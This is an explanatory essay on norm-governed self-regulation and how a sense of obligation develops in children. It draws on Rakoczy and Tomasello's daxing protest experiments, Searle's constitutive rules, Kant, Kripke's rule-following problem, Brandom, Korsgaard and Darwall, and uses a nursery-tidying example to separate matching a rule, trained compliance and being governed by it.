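# Norm-governed self-regulation and how a sense of obligation develops in children

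## Norms, obligations and agents that regulate themselves

Norm-governed self-regulation is the control of one's own conduct by standards of what one ought to do, may do or must not do. Adults do this all day, mostly without noticing, when they queue, keep appointments or lower their voices in a library. Newborns do not regulate themselves in this way, but from about the age of three, children object when others break rules, treat agreements as binding and begin to hold themselves to standards they share with other people. Developmental psychologists want to know how this change happens. Philosophers have been interested in the same capacity for longer, because it bears on what an obligation is and how an obligation can motivate people to act.

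In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) describe a game called "daxing", which an adult taught to young children in a Leipzig laboratory. The player fits two pieces of wood together into a bat and uses it to push a building block across a Styrofoam board until it drops into a gutter at the end. A puppet named Max then said he would dax too, but he tipped the board so that the block slid down by itself, a move the adult had earlier made and marked as a mistake. Although the block still ended up in the gutter, three-year-olds often corrected Max, in words such as "No! It does not go like this!"

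### What people do and what they ought to do

A child who says "It does not go like this" means that Max departed from the way daxing is done, not that the child dislikes his move. Nobody lost anything by it. A norm is a standard of this kind for what people ought to do, may do or must not do in some context.

A norm differs from a descriptive regularity, which is a pattern in what people do. If everyone in an office eats lunch at half past twelve, a colleague who eats at two breaks the pattern, and anyone who predicted otherwise has to revise the prediction, but the colleague has done nothing wrong. If the colleague had promised to meet a friend for lunch at half past twelve and still ate at two, the mistake would be the colleague's, not the forecaster's. English uses "should" both for forecasts, as in "The train should be here by now", and for norms, as in "You should wait your turn".

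Expectations and norms are hard to tell apart in a young child's behaviour. A toddler who copies the way adults use a tool may have learned how people usually use it or how one is supposed to use it, and the copying looks the same. Rakoczy and colleagues therefore looked for protest, because telling someone that he is doing it wrong seems to require a standard, whereas surprise at an odd use requires only an expectation.

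The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Most are unwritten, such as the norm for how close to stand to someone in conversation. A person who adopts a norm uses it to guide her own behaviour and to evaluate anyone's behaviour, including her own.

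Schmidt and Rakoczy, in the entry on normativity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, give four features that identify such a standard. It lasts beyond the moment and does not depend on anyone's preferences. It has force, but people can still violate it, as Max can violate the rules of daxing, whereas the block cannot violate the law of gravity. It is general, applying to anyone in the relevant position, including the person who invokes it. And it usually holds only in a context, so a punch that would be an assault in the street is a legitimate move in a boxing match. Generality is the most demanding feature for a child to grasp, because a child who held Max to the rule but never herself would have understood half of it at best.

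The rule that Max broke is a conventional norm. It could have been different, and agreement or authority can change it. The players of daxing could, for example, agree to make tipping the board the correct move. A moral norm, such as the one against hitting, concerns harm, rights or fairness, and people usually think it applies whatever an authority says. The psychologist Elliot Turiel designed an interview based on this distinction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes it in detail. The interviewer tells a child about a pupil who hits another, or about one who comes to school in pyjamas, and asks whether the act was wrong. The interviewer then asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, or at a different school far away. By their fourth birthday, most children think a school can make it all right to wear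 pyjamas but not to hit.

Critics such as Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt object that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral than Turiel's definition allows. Their objection concerns where the boundary between moral and conventional rules lies, and it does not undermine the finding that young children distinguish the two in familiar cases. A three-year-old can also insist on the right way to dax without knowing that the rule is conventional. Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that children may understand how a practice should go before they understand that it could have gone differently.

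### Rules that create what they govern

Game rules also create new kinds of fact. The philosopher John Searle, who gave the best-known analysis of this feature, calls such rules constitutive and gives their form as "X counts as Y in context C". He contrasts them with regulative rules, which have the form "Do X" and regulate behaviour that would exist without them. For example, people can drive without any rule about sides of the road, and a driver on the wrong side is still driving.

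In a game of chess (the context C), a carved piece of wood (X) counts as a queen (Y), and that status comes with a set of permitted moves. Nothing in the wood makes it a queen. A bottle cap would serve if both players accepted it, and an ivory queen on a shelf has no moves because it isn't part of a game. The formula can also be applied to its own results. Moving the queen onto an open line with the enemy king counts as giving check, and a check from which the king has no legal escape counts as checkmate. A player who leaves the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing has played chess badly, whereas sliding a pawn backward is not a chess move at all.

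Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, calls the Y term a status function, a function that a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-dollar bill can be used to buy things only because people accept it as money. Such statuses carry rights, duties and permissions. Daxing fits the formula on a small scale. Pushing the block with the bat counts as daxing in the context of the game, and Max entered that context by announcing that he would dax. The three-year-olds hardly ever protested when he performed the same act outside it.

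Hindriks and Guala argued in 2014 that constitutive rules are not a separate kind and can be reduced to regulative rules. In their example, two players could each use a piece of land. Each follows the strategy of using it if he occupied it first and keeping off if the other did. Neither does better by deviating alone, so the pattern sustains itself, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Hindriks and Guala then sum up the pattern by saying that the first occupant has a right to exclusive use. Searle replied that this right appears only in the summary, because the strategies settle what each player does but give neither player a claim on the other.

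Searle takes a side in this dispute, and a defender of the reduction might say that a right just is such a pattern once the players represent it to themselves. The example is still useful, because two animals that stay off each other's ground and two neighbours who respect each other's property could behave alike on every occasion an observer recorded.

### What an obligation adds

Searle remarks in the same article that all rules are normative, but not all create obligations. Max got daxing wrong, but it is much less clear that he owed anybody a correct move. An obligation is a requirement that a person feels bound by whether or not she wants to act on it, and others may rightly object if she breaks it.

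In *The moral psychology of obligation*, the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello (2020) names two features that any theory of obligation has to explain. The first is its demanding force, which he puts in the words "I don't want to, but I have to". Unlike hunger and curiosity, which draw a person toward something, obligation is felt as pressure, and failing to meet it brings guilt. The second feature is social. Obligations typically arise from agreements and promises, and when someone breaks one, the injured party protests and the offender apologises, justifies the act or makes an excuse. Tomasello's explanation, that both features come from acting together as a "we", is more contested than the features themselves.

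Searle compares obligations with desires. Someone who drinks a beer because she wants one has a desire, and that desire is her reason. Someone who has made a promise first recognises that she has a reason to act, and this recognition can give rise to a desire to do so. Searle grants that many people recognise their obligations and remain unmoved, so an obligation does not guarantee the behaviour. Tomasello calls the demanding force of obligation coercive, while Schmidt and Rakoczy call the force of norms noncoercive, but the disagreement is verbal. Tomasello is probably describing how an obligation feels to the person who has it, while Schmidt and Rakoczy are probably describing how norms influence people, which is by giving them reasons rather than forcing them.

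Force alone would not distinguish obligation from fear, though. An employee who stays late because the boss is watching can also say that she doesn't want to but has to. The definition therefore also includes the exchange of protests and excuses. A person who offers an honest excuse accepts that the standard applied to her and that the other person had standing to complain, and disputes only how much blame she deserves. The employee accepts neither point. She would go home if the boss left, and she would not feel that she had let anyone down.

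Promises show the same structure. If Anna promises to help Ben move house, she has an obligation and Ben has a right to expect her, and neither makes sense without the other. Tomasello takes this point from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. He also notes that an outsider may judge that Anna has an obligation she does not believe she has. An obligation is therefore different from a sense of obligation, and psychologists try to trace how the sense of obligation develops.

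### Self-regulation as feedback control

"Regulation" has a fairly exact meaning in this literature, taken from engineering. A regulating system compares a measured value with a reference value and acts to bring the difference to zero. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it switches the heating on, keeps measuring, and switches the heating off when the room reaches 20. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the cycle starts again. The parts of such a system are a goal, an action, monitoring of the result, and correction. Tomasello's *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024) uses control systems of this kind, including thermostats and self-driving cars, as the model for agency in general.

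A reference value can be a goal as well as a temperature. For a child who daxes, it might be "block in the gutter", which tipping the board achieves as well as pushing does. If it is instead "block pushed into the gutter with the bat", tipping the board produces an error even though the block reaches the gutter. Only a child whose reference value includes how the block gets there has grounds to object when Max tips the board.

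Complaining about Max is a way of correcting somebody else. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* (Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello, 2026) sorts feedback systems by who regulates whom. A person can monitor and correct herself. Partners in a joint task can correct each other, as when one protests because the other has walked off halfway through. Across a whole group, social norms and institutions let people who have never met correct one another by the same standard. Li and colleagues describe a social norm as an agreement between partners, scaled up until "we" includes every member of the group. "Agreement" is a loose word for this, since children grow up under many norms that nobody asked them to accept.

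In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Tomasello describes four forms of agent built on feedback control, in the order he thinks they evolved. Goal-directed agents, the ancient vertebrates, decide whether to act on an opportunity. Intentional agents, the ancient mammals, compare possible actions before choosing one. Rational agents, the ancient great apes, also monitor and revise their own decision-making. Socially normative agents, ancient humans, add a standard that belongs to a "we", which each member uses to regulate herself and may use to correct the others.

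The evolutionary order is a reconstruction that uses living lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees as stand-ins for extinct ancestors. The proposal is easier to check in children. In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello (2024) puts one shift at 9 to 12 months, when infants begin to imagine possibilities, and another at three to four years, when they begin to represent what must or ought to be so. The children who corrected Max were just beginning this later shift.

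### The question

A thermostat has a reference value, monitors the room's temperature and corrects any error, but nobody thinks it has an obligation to do so. If the room stays cold, the householder has the thermostat repaired but doesn't hold it responsible. Feedback control may be necessary for following a norm, but it is not enough. What distinguishes an agent that is governed by a norm from one that only behaves as if it were?

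Two children might both push the block with the bat every time, but for different reasons that nobody can see as long as the game runs smoothly. One pushes because pushing has brought praise and tipping has brought a frown. She has no idea that there is a right way to do it, so her behaviour is trained compliance. The other controls her pushing by a standard that she, Max or anyone else could meet or fail to meet, which makes it norm-governed action.

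That difference does not depend on whether training took place. Children learn the norms around them from other people, with a good deal of praise and scolding, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that general associative and reinforcement learning is enough to explain how they do it. If Heyes is right, training can produce an agent governed by norms, and the difference depends on what the child acquired through training. What the child acquires need not be a sentence in the head. Among the proposals that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, one locates norms in the models that guide skilled action, and another in a learning system's stored map of which situations bring reward. On the second proposal, there is very little difference between a trained habit and a norm.

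How often someone follows a norm doesn't show whether they feel bound by it. A child could be trained to follow a norm perfectly without feeling any obligation, while a person who feels bound by a promise may still break it and be ashamed afterward.

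## Matching a rule, complying with it and being governed by it

At the end of a nursery morning, four children put the blocks away in the box by the window, as the rule requires. One wants her hands free, and the box is nearest. Another has put blocks there every morning for a year and now does it without thinking. A third expects to be scolded for leaving a block anywhere else. The fourth puts them there because that is the rule.

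All four children match the rule. The lucky child only matches it, since she would have used the toy basket if it had been closer. The child of habit and the frightened child show trained compliance, because praise built the habit and scolding built the fear. Only the last child's action is norm-governed. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, describes rule-following as action in which something general seems both to guide people and to constrain them "normatively". Each of the other three children lacks at least one of these two features.

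Real children mix these motives. The child who follows the rule probably tidies out of habit on most mornings too, much as an adult stops at a red light while thinking about dinner. She doesn't have to think of the rule each time, but she does have to go back to it when the box is missing or a friend asks where something belongs. The four children behave differently only when something changes, and philosophers who have written about rules give some guidance about which changes to look for.

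### Acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child buys as cheaply as anybody else. The merchant treats his customers honestly, but honesty is profitable where trade is brisk, so his fair prices do not show that he acts on a principle of honesty. In Kant's terms, he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty.

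Kant thinks self-interest is fairly easy to tell apart from duty. He finds it harder to judge the motive of someone who does what duty requires and also enjoys it, such as a warm-hearted man who likes to see others happy. To separate duty from sympathy, Kant imagines that grief has extinguished the man's sympathy and that he still helps people. An experimenter can use the same method by removing the rival motive and checking whether the behaviour continues.

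The two motives also work differently in deliberation. Someone who tells the truth out of worry has to consider what might follow from a lie, and if the lie seems safe, she no longer has a reason to be honest. The frightened child, similarly, checks where the teacher is. Someone who is truthful from duty needs no reason beyond the fact that the statement would be a lie. In a passage reprinted in Lumen Learning's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant makes the general point by contrasting things in nature, which work according to laws, with rational beings, which can act according to their conception of laws. A dropped block falls according to the law of gravity, but only someone with a conception of where blocks belong can put one away because it belongs there.

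Whether an action has moral worth is a separate question from whether a norm governs it. Kant denies moral worth to the warm-hearted man's help, which many readers have found perverse, but a child who loves tidying can still be governed by the rule about blocks, provided she would put them away on a day when tidying bored her. Kant's deeper worry, as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2024) reads him in *How We Can Be Free*, was how pure practical reason can motivate us at all. Kant also concedes, in a passage that SparkNotes' *Second Section* reproduces, that nobody can find one certain example of action from pure duty. An observer can rule out particular rival motives one at a time but can never rule out all of them.

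### Why past behaviour fits many rules

Kant assumes there is a definite principle on which a person acts or fails to act. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, in *Philosophical Investigations*, cast doubt on this assumption. In 1982 Saul Kripke turned those remarks into an argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out.

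Suppose a woman has never dealt with numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should now answer 5. Every sum she has done fits both functions. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he argues that none of the candidate facts does. Even an instruction she memorised doesn't rule it out, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words too.

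A child at nursery has put every block in the box, and so far all the blocks have been wooden. Her behaviour therefore fits both "blocks go in the box" and "wooden things go in the box". What she does with a plastic block will show which of these two rules still fits, but however many mornings she is observed, there will be other rules that fit everything she has done and differ about some toy she hasn't handled.

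The encyclopedia describes three problems with the view that her dispositions, meaning what she would do with toys she has not yet seen, settle the matter. First, people's dispositions are finite, so nobody is disposed to add numbers too large for a brain to hold. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri although it will never get there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could arrive there unchanged, whereas adding such numbers might take a brain the size of the universe. Second, people make systematic mistakes. A pupil who always forgets to carry gives 28 for 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fix what she means by "plus", then 28 is the right answer for her. Third, a disposition concerns what she will say, while what she means by "plus" seems to bear on what she should say.

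The problem about mistakes matters most for the study of children. A child who always puts the half-moon block in the basket with the toy animals is either repeatedly breaking the rule about blocks or following her own rule, under which the half-moon isn't a block. We can't tell which from a list of where she puts things. It would help to know whether she moves the half-moon when she comes across it among the animals.

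Philosophers disagree about how strong the "should" is. Some hold that meaning something by a word obliges a speaker to use it in certain ways. Others think it only makes some uses correct and others incorrect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a hypothetical "should": if the woman intends to go on as before, she should say 125. The weaker reading is enough for both the blocks and daxing.

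Kripke, replying to the sceptic on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that no fact makes it the case that someone means addition rather than quaddition, and tries to keep ordinary talk of meaning without one. Non-reductionists reply that meaning addition is a fact of its own kind, which nobody can explain in other terms; Kripke called that desperate. David Lewis defended the naive answer that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is doing something different. Since nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to switch, on his view she means addition. Critics object that people know what they mean without inferring it from the simplest account of their past usage. That is a fair complaint about self-knowledge, but an experimenter watching a child has to infer the rule anyway and can reasonably prefer the less contrived one, though the conclusion will only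 be probable.

### Explicit rules, regularities and what lies between

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) opens with arguments against two simple accounts of what a norm is. The first, regulism, is the view that an act is correct if it conforms to an explicit rule. Suppose the teacher labels the box "Blocks here". A child can apply the label rightly or wrongly, since she has to know whether dominoes count as blocks and whether "here" means inside the box or next to it. A second label explaining the first could also be misapplied, and so could a third. At some point the child must be able to apply a rule correctly without consulting another one.

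Regularism avoids the regress by identifying the norm with a pattern in what people do, but then nothing counts as a mistake. As *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) explains, any finite run of performances is consistent with infinitely many norms. The half-moon in the basket breaks the pattern "blocks go in the box" but fits the pattern "blocks go in the box, except half-moons". We can call it an error only if we have already picked the first pattern as the norm.

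Wilfrid Sellars, on whom Brandom draws heavily, had looked for something between the two. In a 1974 passage that Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Sellars defines pattern-governed behaviour as behaviour that shows a pattern, but not because anyone intends it to. Reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to behave that way and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. The child of habit fits this description. Unlike the lucky child's tidying, hers is no coincidence, because adults who had the rule in mind trained her to do it.

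Sellars accordingly separates rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, but only the person who looks after the clocks can do anything about it. In the same way, "toddlers ought to put blocks in the box" is at first a task for the adults, and it becomes a rule of action for the toddler once she can act on it herself. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars explains meaning by rule-governed moves and transitions without clearly explaining what these are. Similarly, Sellars clearly describes the trained toddler and the adult who trains her, but is much less clear about how the toddler becomes such an adult.

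Brandom proposes that norms are implicit in practice, in the way participants treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. On this view, the half-moon is in the wrong place because the others take it out and put it where it belongs. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* replies that the same difficulty recurs for these attitudes. Described as bare behaviour, a child's pulling the half-moon out of the basket may be an objection to blocks among the animals, to curved things among the animals, or to something else. Describing the attitudes by what they are about assumes the content that needed explaining. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls this opening chapter one of the most unsatisfactory sections of the book, which aims more broadly to take the social norm as primitive and explain meaning by it. A psychologist can use the proposal without trying to reduce norms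 to behaviour. A child's objection is evidence about which norm she holds, but it needs interpreting just as her sorting did.

### Governing oneself and answering to others

Unlike Brandom, who looks for the norm in what people do to one another, Korsgaard looks for it in how a person directs herself. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) defines normative self-government as the capacity to be motivated to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. She calls this a feature of the form of moral motivation, not its content. For example, two animals may both share food, so the content is the same, while only one shares because it thinks it should.

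Korsgaard (2007) argues in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* that a self-conscious agent notices both that she is tempted to do something and what tempts her, so she can ask whether that is a reason to do it. She adopts a principle if she answers yes, and commands herself to act otherwise if she answers no. Either way, she acts on her own authority and is accountable to herself if she fails. On this account, a child who wants to leave the blocks because lunch smells good would ask whether the smell is a reason to leave them.

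Hardly any three-year-old deliberates like that, so the account needs to describe a structure that reflection can reveal, not a conversation that takes place every time. Stephen Darwall raises a different objection. He imagines a "naive practical reasoner" who thinks carefully about which states of the world are worth bringing about and acts on her conclusions. Darwall argues that she reflects perfectly well without discovering any power to bind herself. Korsgaard rejects the example but concedes a similar point, that self-authority alone shows only that I owe it to myself to treat you in a certain way, not that I owe it to you.

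Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains what it is to owe something to another person with the example of someone standing on your foot. A grimace would be enough to show him that you are in pain, and he might move because pain is bad and he is well placed to end it. Or you might demand that he move. The demand gives him a reason he can accept only if he also accepts your authority to make it, and with it your right to complain if he stays put. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason.

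Second-personal competence is the ability to respond properly to such reasons. In Korsgaard's summary, a competent person acknowledges the force of a demand and imposes it on herself, instead of giving in for fear of retaliation. Darwall's fuller definition, which Tomasello quotes, includes judging which demands would be warranted and making those demands of oneself. Pets and young infants lack this competence. The frightened child may have it, but she isn't using it when she tidies, because she is responding to the teacher's scolding as a threat, much as a boxer, in Darwall's comparison, respects an opponent's left jab.

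Darwall argues against equating norms with obligations, using the example of a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet. The man treats this norm as overriding every other reason, but denies that anyone has the standing to demand that he follow it. Darwall thinks this description is coherent. The man is governed by a norm, but he cannot consistently believe that he is morally obligated or that anyone has a right to his care. A child who puts blocks where they go might be in the same position.

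R. Jay Wallace raised the main objection to making demands so basic. When a sergeant orders troops to fall in, the order gives them a new reason to act. Blaming a man for hitting someone does not, because he already had a reason not to hit. Wallace suggests that duties owed by one person to another are more fundamental than demands. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, answers by distinguishing two kinds of authority. The person to whom a duty is owed has an individual authority to insist on it or to forgive its breach. Everyone, including bystanders and the offender, shares a representative authority to hold people to what morality requires. Schaab (2022), in *Moral Obligation*, considers the differences between the two accounts subtle but their consequences for moral psychology vast. If Darwall is right, a bystander who objects to a wrong has her own authority to do so and is not just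 meddling in the victim's affairs. Tomasello accepts much of this but complains that it leaves open why people care about being blamed and how an infant who lacks the necessary competence develops it.

### Why no single observation is enough

These agents are easy to mistake for one another, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a child would gain 3 units of enjoyment by leaving the blocks on the floor and running outside, but would lose 10 if she were scolded. If *p* is the probability that the teacher notices, the expected loss from leaving the blocks is 10*p*. The frightened child tidies when 10*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.3. With the teacher beside her and *p* at 0.9, the expected loss is 9 and she tidies. With the teacher at the far end of the garden and *p* at 0.1, the expected loss is 1 and she runs outside.

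Another child incurs an internal penalty of 4 for breaking whatever rule is in force, whether or not anyone sees. She tidies when 4 + 10*p* > 3, which is true even when *p* is zero. The child who acts from habit also tidies regardless of *p*, but without weighing anything. To tell these two children apart, the teacher has to change the rule, for instance by announcing that blocks now go on the shelf.

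| | Teacher close by (*p* = 0.9) | Nobody watching (*p* = 0) | Teacher close by, blocks now go on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened child | Uses the box | Leaves the blocks | Uses the shelf |
| Child of habit | Uses the box | Uses the box | Uses the box |
| Child with an internal cost of 4 | Uses the box | Uses the box | Uses the shelf |

No single column separates all three children. They all behave the same under close watch, only the frightened child breaks the rule when alone, and only the child acting from habit fails to follow the new rule.

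Weaker commitment is even harder to detect. A child with an internal cost of 2 tidies when *p* is above 0.1, but so does a child with no internal cost who dreads the scolding three times as much, at 30 units. An internal cost of 4 could also represent either guilt at falling short of a standard or dread that the child still feels at the sight of blocks on the floor because of past scoldings. The model represents the size of the internal cost but not its source.

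### Five tests and their hard cases

An agent governed by a norm should follow it where it applies and drop it where it doesn't. A child acting from habit fails to do this when the blocks move to the shelf. But sensitivity to context is weak evidence that a norm governs behavior, since a pigeon can learn to peck when a light is green and not when it is red, with no idea that pecking at red would be wrong. It is better evidence if the child's behavior changes without any reward for the change, as when the teacher says that today the blocks are cargo and belong in the cart, and the child adjusts at once.

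A child who grasps a norm should also apply it to anyone in the relevant role, including herself. A child who merely expects people to act a certain way can appear to be doing this, unless we can see whether she treats an exception as an error or only as a surprise. Private vows also fit this account, but the role is narrower. A woman who has sworn off sugar does not expect her friends to refuse cake, but she would think that anyone who had made the same vow ought to keep it.

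Brandom and Darwall both give reasons to look at whether a child corrects others. But correcting others is not sufficient for following a norm, since a sheepdog turns back a stray without supposing that the sheep has done wrong. Nor is it necessary, because Darwall's foot-avoider follows his norm exactly and need not hold anyone accountable. Researchers can therefore learn more from what a child appeals to when she corrects someone than from how often she does it.

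Kant's method and the second column of the table both suggest looking for self-correction when nobody is watching, and psychologists have done this by leaving children alone with forbidden toys. Passing this test does not prove that a child is governed by the rule. A child who believes that Father Christmas sees everything may pass because for her *p* never reaches zero. Self-correction can also be mere habit, as when a touch typist working alone fixes a slip. Failing the test is inconclusive too, because people sometimes break rules they accept.

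The last test is whether an agent can give reasons for a norm or revise it. Korsgaard's reflective agent does best here. Reasons are easy to repeat without understanding, and a lawyer can argue ably for a rule she thinks absurd. A three-year-old, meanwhile, may understand where the blocks go but be unable to say why. Wittgenstein thought that everyone's justifications run out somewhere and that people then simply act. Revision is harder to imitate. If a child suggests moving the big blocks to the shelf because the lid won't close, and then keeps to the new arrangement herself, she is treating the rule as a standard that can be better or worse. She isn't treating it that way if she announces a new rule each time she is about to break the old one.

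### The objection that all children are trained

The distinction matters even if reward learning explains how the fourth child came to follow the rule, as Heyes's account implies, because it concerns how the child works now rather than how the child came to be that way. Suppose two pupils recite the multiplication table until they know it by heart. One can only recite. The other hears "seven eights are fifty-four" and says it can't be right, because seven sevens are forty-nine and another seven makes fifty-six. Their teacher can tell them apart by setting a new problem, without knowing how they learned. Sellars's account requires that children who are trained to follow rules come to be governed by them, since every adult who trains a child on purpose was once a child in training.

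Adults could also train a child to pass these tests, an objection that applies to any fixed list of tests. They could reward her for correcting friends, film her secretly and praise her for tidying alone, and drill her in reasons. But she would need new training for every rule. A child who treats rules as standards needs to hear only once that scissors go in the drawer. She then puts hers there, tells a friend to do the same, and goes back for the pair she left on the table. If reward learning can produce a child who does all this after being told once, that would explain how she has the capacity, not show that she lacks it.

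A child's history still matters as evidence. If her parents have praised her for the very response an experimenter is looking for, that response reveals little about how she is organised. A made-up game such as daxing is useful because no child has been praised or scolded over it before.

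## Young children's protest when others break a rule

When a three-year-old tells the puppet Max that the made-up game of daxing does not go like this, she may be defending a rule or just dislike seeing the board tipped. To find out which, Rakoczy and colleagues had Max tip the board both when tipping was a mistake and when it wasn't. A child defending the rule should object only when tipping is a mistake, whereas dislike of tipping should lead her to object both times.

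They tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from urban daycare centres and gave each child four tasks. In two of them Max's act was a mistake. With daxing, for example, the adult called only pushing "daxing" and treated tipping as an accident. After the child had a turn, Max came back and announced that he was going to dax. In the other two tasks the adult also demonstrated two actions, but named neither and treated them as equally good. Max announced only that he was going to show the child something. He then performed the same kind of act in all four tasks, twice in each, for about 15 seconds each time.

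An observer sorted the children's reactions from videotape. Normative protests used the language of rules, such as "It does not go like this!" Imperative protests were commands without that language, such as "No! Not in this hole!" or "Take the stick!" Commands are ambiguous because a child who tells someone to put the block in another hole may know that the first hole is wrong or may just prefer the other one. Rakoczy and colleagues argue that commands still count as indirect evidence if children give more of them when an act is a mistake than when the same act is not. The score for each task reflected only the child's strongest protest, not the number of protests.

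Three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, produced significantly more normative protest when Max's act was a mistake. When commands were also counted as protest, children of both ages protested more at mistakes, with no sign that the size of this difference depended on age. Rakoczy and colleagues conclude that two-year-olds may have the same awareness of rules as three-year-olds, though perhaps only "in embryonic form".

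Some of the quiet children may have been shy. Before the main tasks, Max made practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed, so that the children would get used to him and to stepping in. Children who stepped in during this warm-up also tended to protest later (a correlation of .46, or .32 with age held constant). In *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, a review of this research, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) accordingly treat spontaneous protest as very good evidence that a child understands a norm, and silence as inconclusive. The warm-up may also have taught children that Max is a puppet who gets things wrong. That could have raised the total amount of protest, but it can't explain why children protested more in one condition than in the other, since every child had the same warm-up and took part in both conditions.

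### The same act after a different announcement

In the tipping experiment, unlike the comparison tasks, children had watched the adult treat tipping as an accident before they saw Max make his mistake. This is a weakness because a child might have learned from the adult that tipping is bad and complained about it without understanding that it mattered whether Max was playing the game.

In a second experiment, Rakoczy and colleagues removed this difference. An adult and a three-year-old first built with some blocks. The adult then introduced a new game called daxing, in which one block, half red and half blue, served as a die. When it landed with blue on top, the player could put a block into the matching hole in a Styrofoam wall. After they had played for a while, Max arrived and built with the blocks. In one condition he had just said he was going to dax too, and in the other he had said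 he was going to build instead.

This is a stronger control because the children had learned a game in both conditions, Max did the same thing in both, and nobody had ever treated building as a mistake, so only his announcement could make it one. The 24 three-year-olds protested far more when he had said he would dax. Once stable differences between children were set aside, condition accounted for about half of the variation in their normative protest, compared with about a third in the tipping experiment. Another 24 children, aged two, played a simpler version without the die. They produced too little normative protest to analyse, but they too protested more at the mistake when commands were included in the count.

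If Max says "dax" and then builds, a child who protests may be correcting his use of the word and not his play. The child would still be applying a standard, but one for words. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that marked the context by location instead of by an announcement. At one location people used familiar objects in the ordinary way, and at another the same objects had special functions in a game. Someone then used an object in the ordinary way at one of the two locations. Three-year-olds protested when this happened at the game's location but not at the other, so they did not need a verbal cue to know which rules were in force.

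Two-year-olds did not distinguish the two locations, although children of about the same age had distinguished Max's two announcements. Keeping track of a place may be harder than remembering what someone has just said, or the younger children may have been reacting to the mismatch between Max's words and his act. Either way, the evidence that children understand rules as context-specific is much firmer at three than at two.

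Children correct other people at even younger ages. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) report that 18-month-olds who were taught a simple game-like action corrected people who did something else. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest in a review that infants of this age may understand how "we", the two of us, do something, without yet fully realizing that the same standard applies to anyone who joins in.

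### Rules that nobody states

In both daxing experiments, an adult explained how to play the game, so the children might have been repeating what they had been told. Pretend play also has rules, but hardly anyone states them. If two people agree to pretend that an empty cup is full of tea, calling it empty becomes a mistake, even though no one has stated that rule.

*Taking Fiction Seriously* (Rakoczy, 2008) used this feature of pretence to test 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. An adult brought out a toy frying pan and some clothespins, declared that one clothespin was a knife and the others were carrots, and pretended with the child to peel, fry and eat the carrots. Max then joined in, saying he would eat something too. Sometimes he picked up a carrot and made eating noises, and sometimes he did the same with the knife.

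Three-year-olds protested in 50 per cent of the tasks in which Max made a mistake of this kind and in 8 per cent of the others. For two-year-olds the figures were 21 per cent and zero. Seventeen of the 24 three-year-olds and eight of the 24 two-year-olds protested at least once. These figures include mild corrections such as "This is a knife. That is a carrot!", but the difference between the conditions remained at both ages when Rakoczy counted only objections that contained "no" or explicit rule language. The few protests at Max's correct acts concerned other rules of the pretence. When Max began to eat a carrot, for example, one child told him, "No! You have to cook it first!"

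The adult turned away and read while Max, the puppet, was eating, so that children would not leave the correcting to her. This also makes it less likely that they protested to win her approval, though she was still in the room and they could tell her about it afterwards. Rakoczy used a puppet because pilot work had shown that young children are more reluctant to criticise adults. Max had not made any practice mistakes beforehand for the children to correct.

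Rakoczy is cautious about the age difference because three-year-olds also did more pretending of their own than two-year-olds when Max ate a carrot as he should. They may have been more involved in the game as well as more aware of its rules.

### Norms inferred from a single action

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested whether three-year-olds would infer a norm without instruction. Even in pretend play, the adult had told the children which clothespin was the knife. Here, the adult never named the action, called it a game or said how it should go. One of the four tasks resembled daxing, with a suction head in place of the bat. The child watched the adult push the block and could then do what she liked with the objects before Max tipped the board.

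With some children, the adult handled the objects confidently, as if he knew them and was doing what people usually do with them. With others, he looked puzzled and seemed to make the action up on the spot. He also either performed the action for the child, saying her name and making eye contact, or sat at a separate table and ignored her. This second comparison tested the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy. According to the theory, signals such as eye contact lead children to treat what an adult shows them as general knowledge, so children should have protested more when the adult addressed them.

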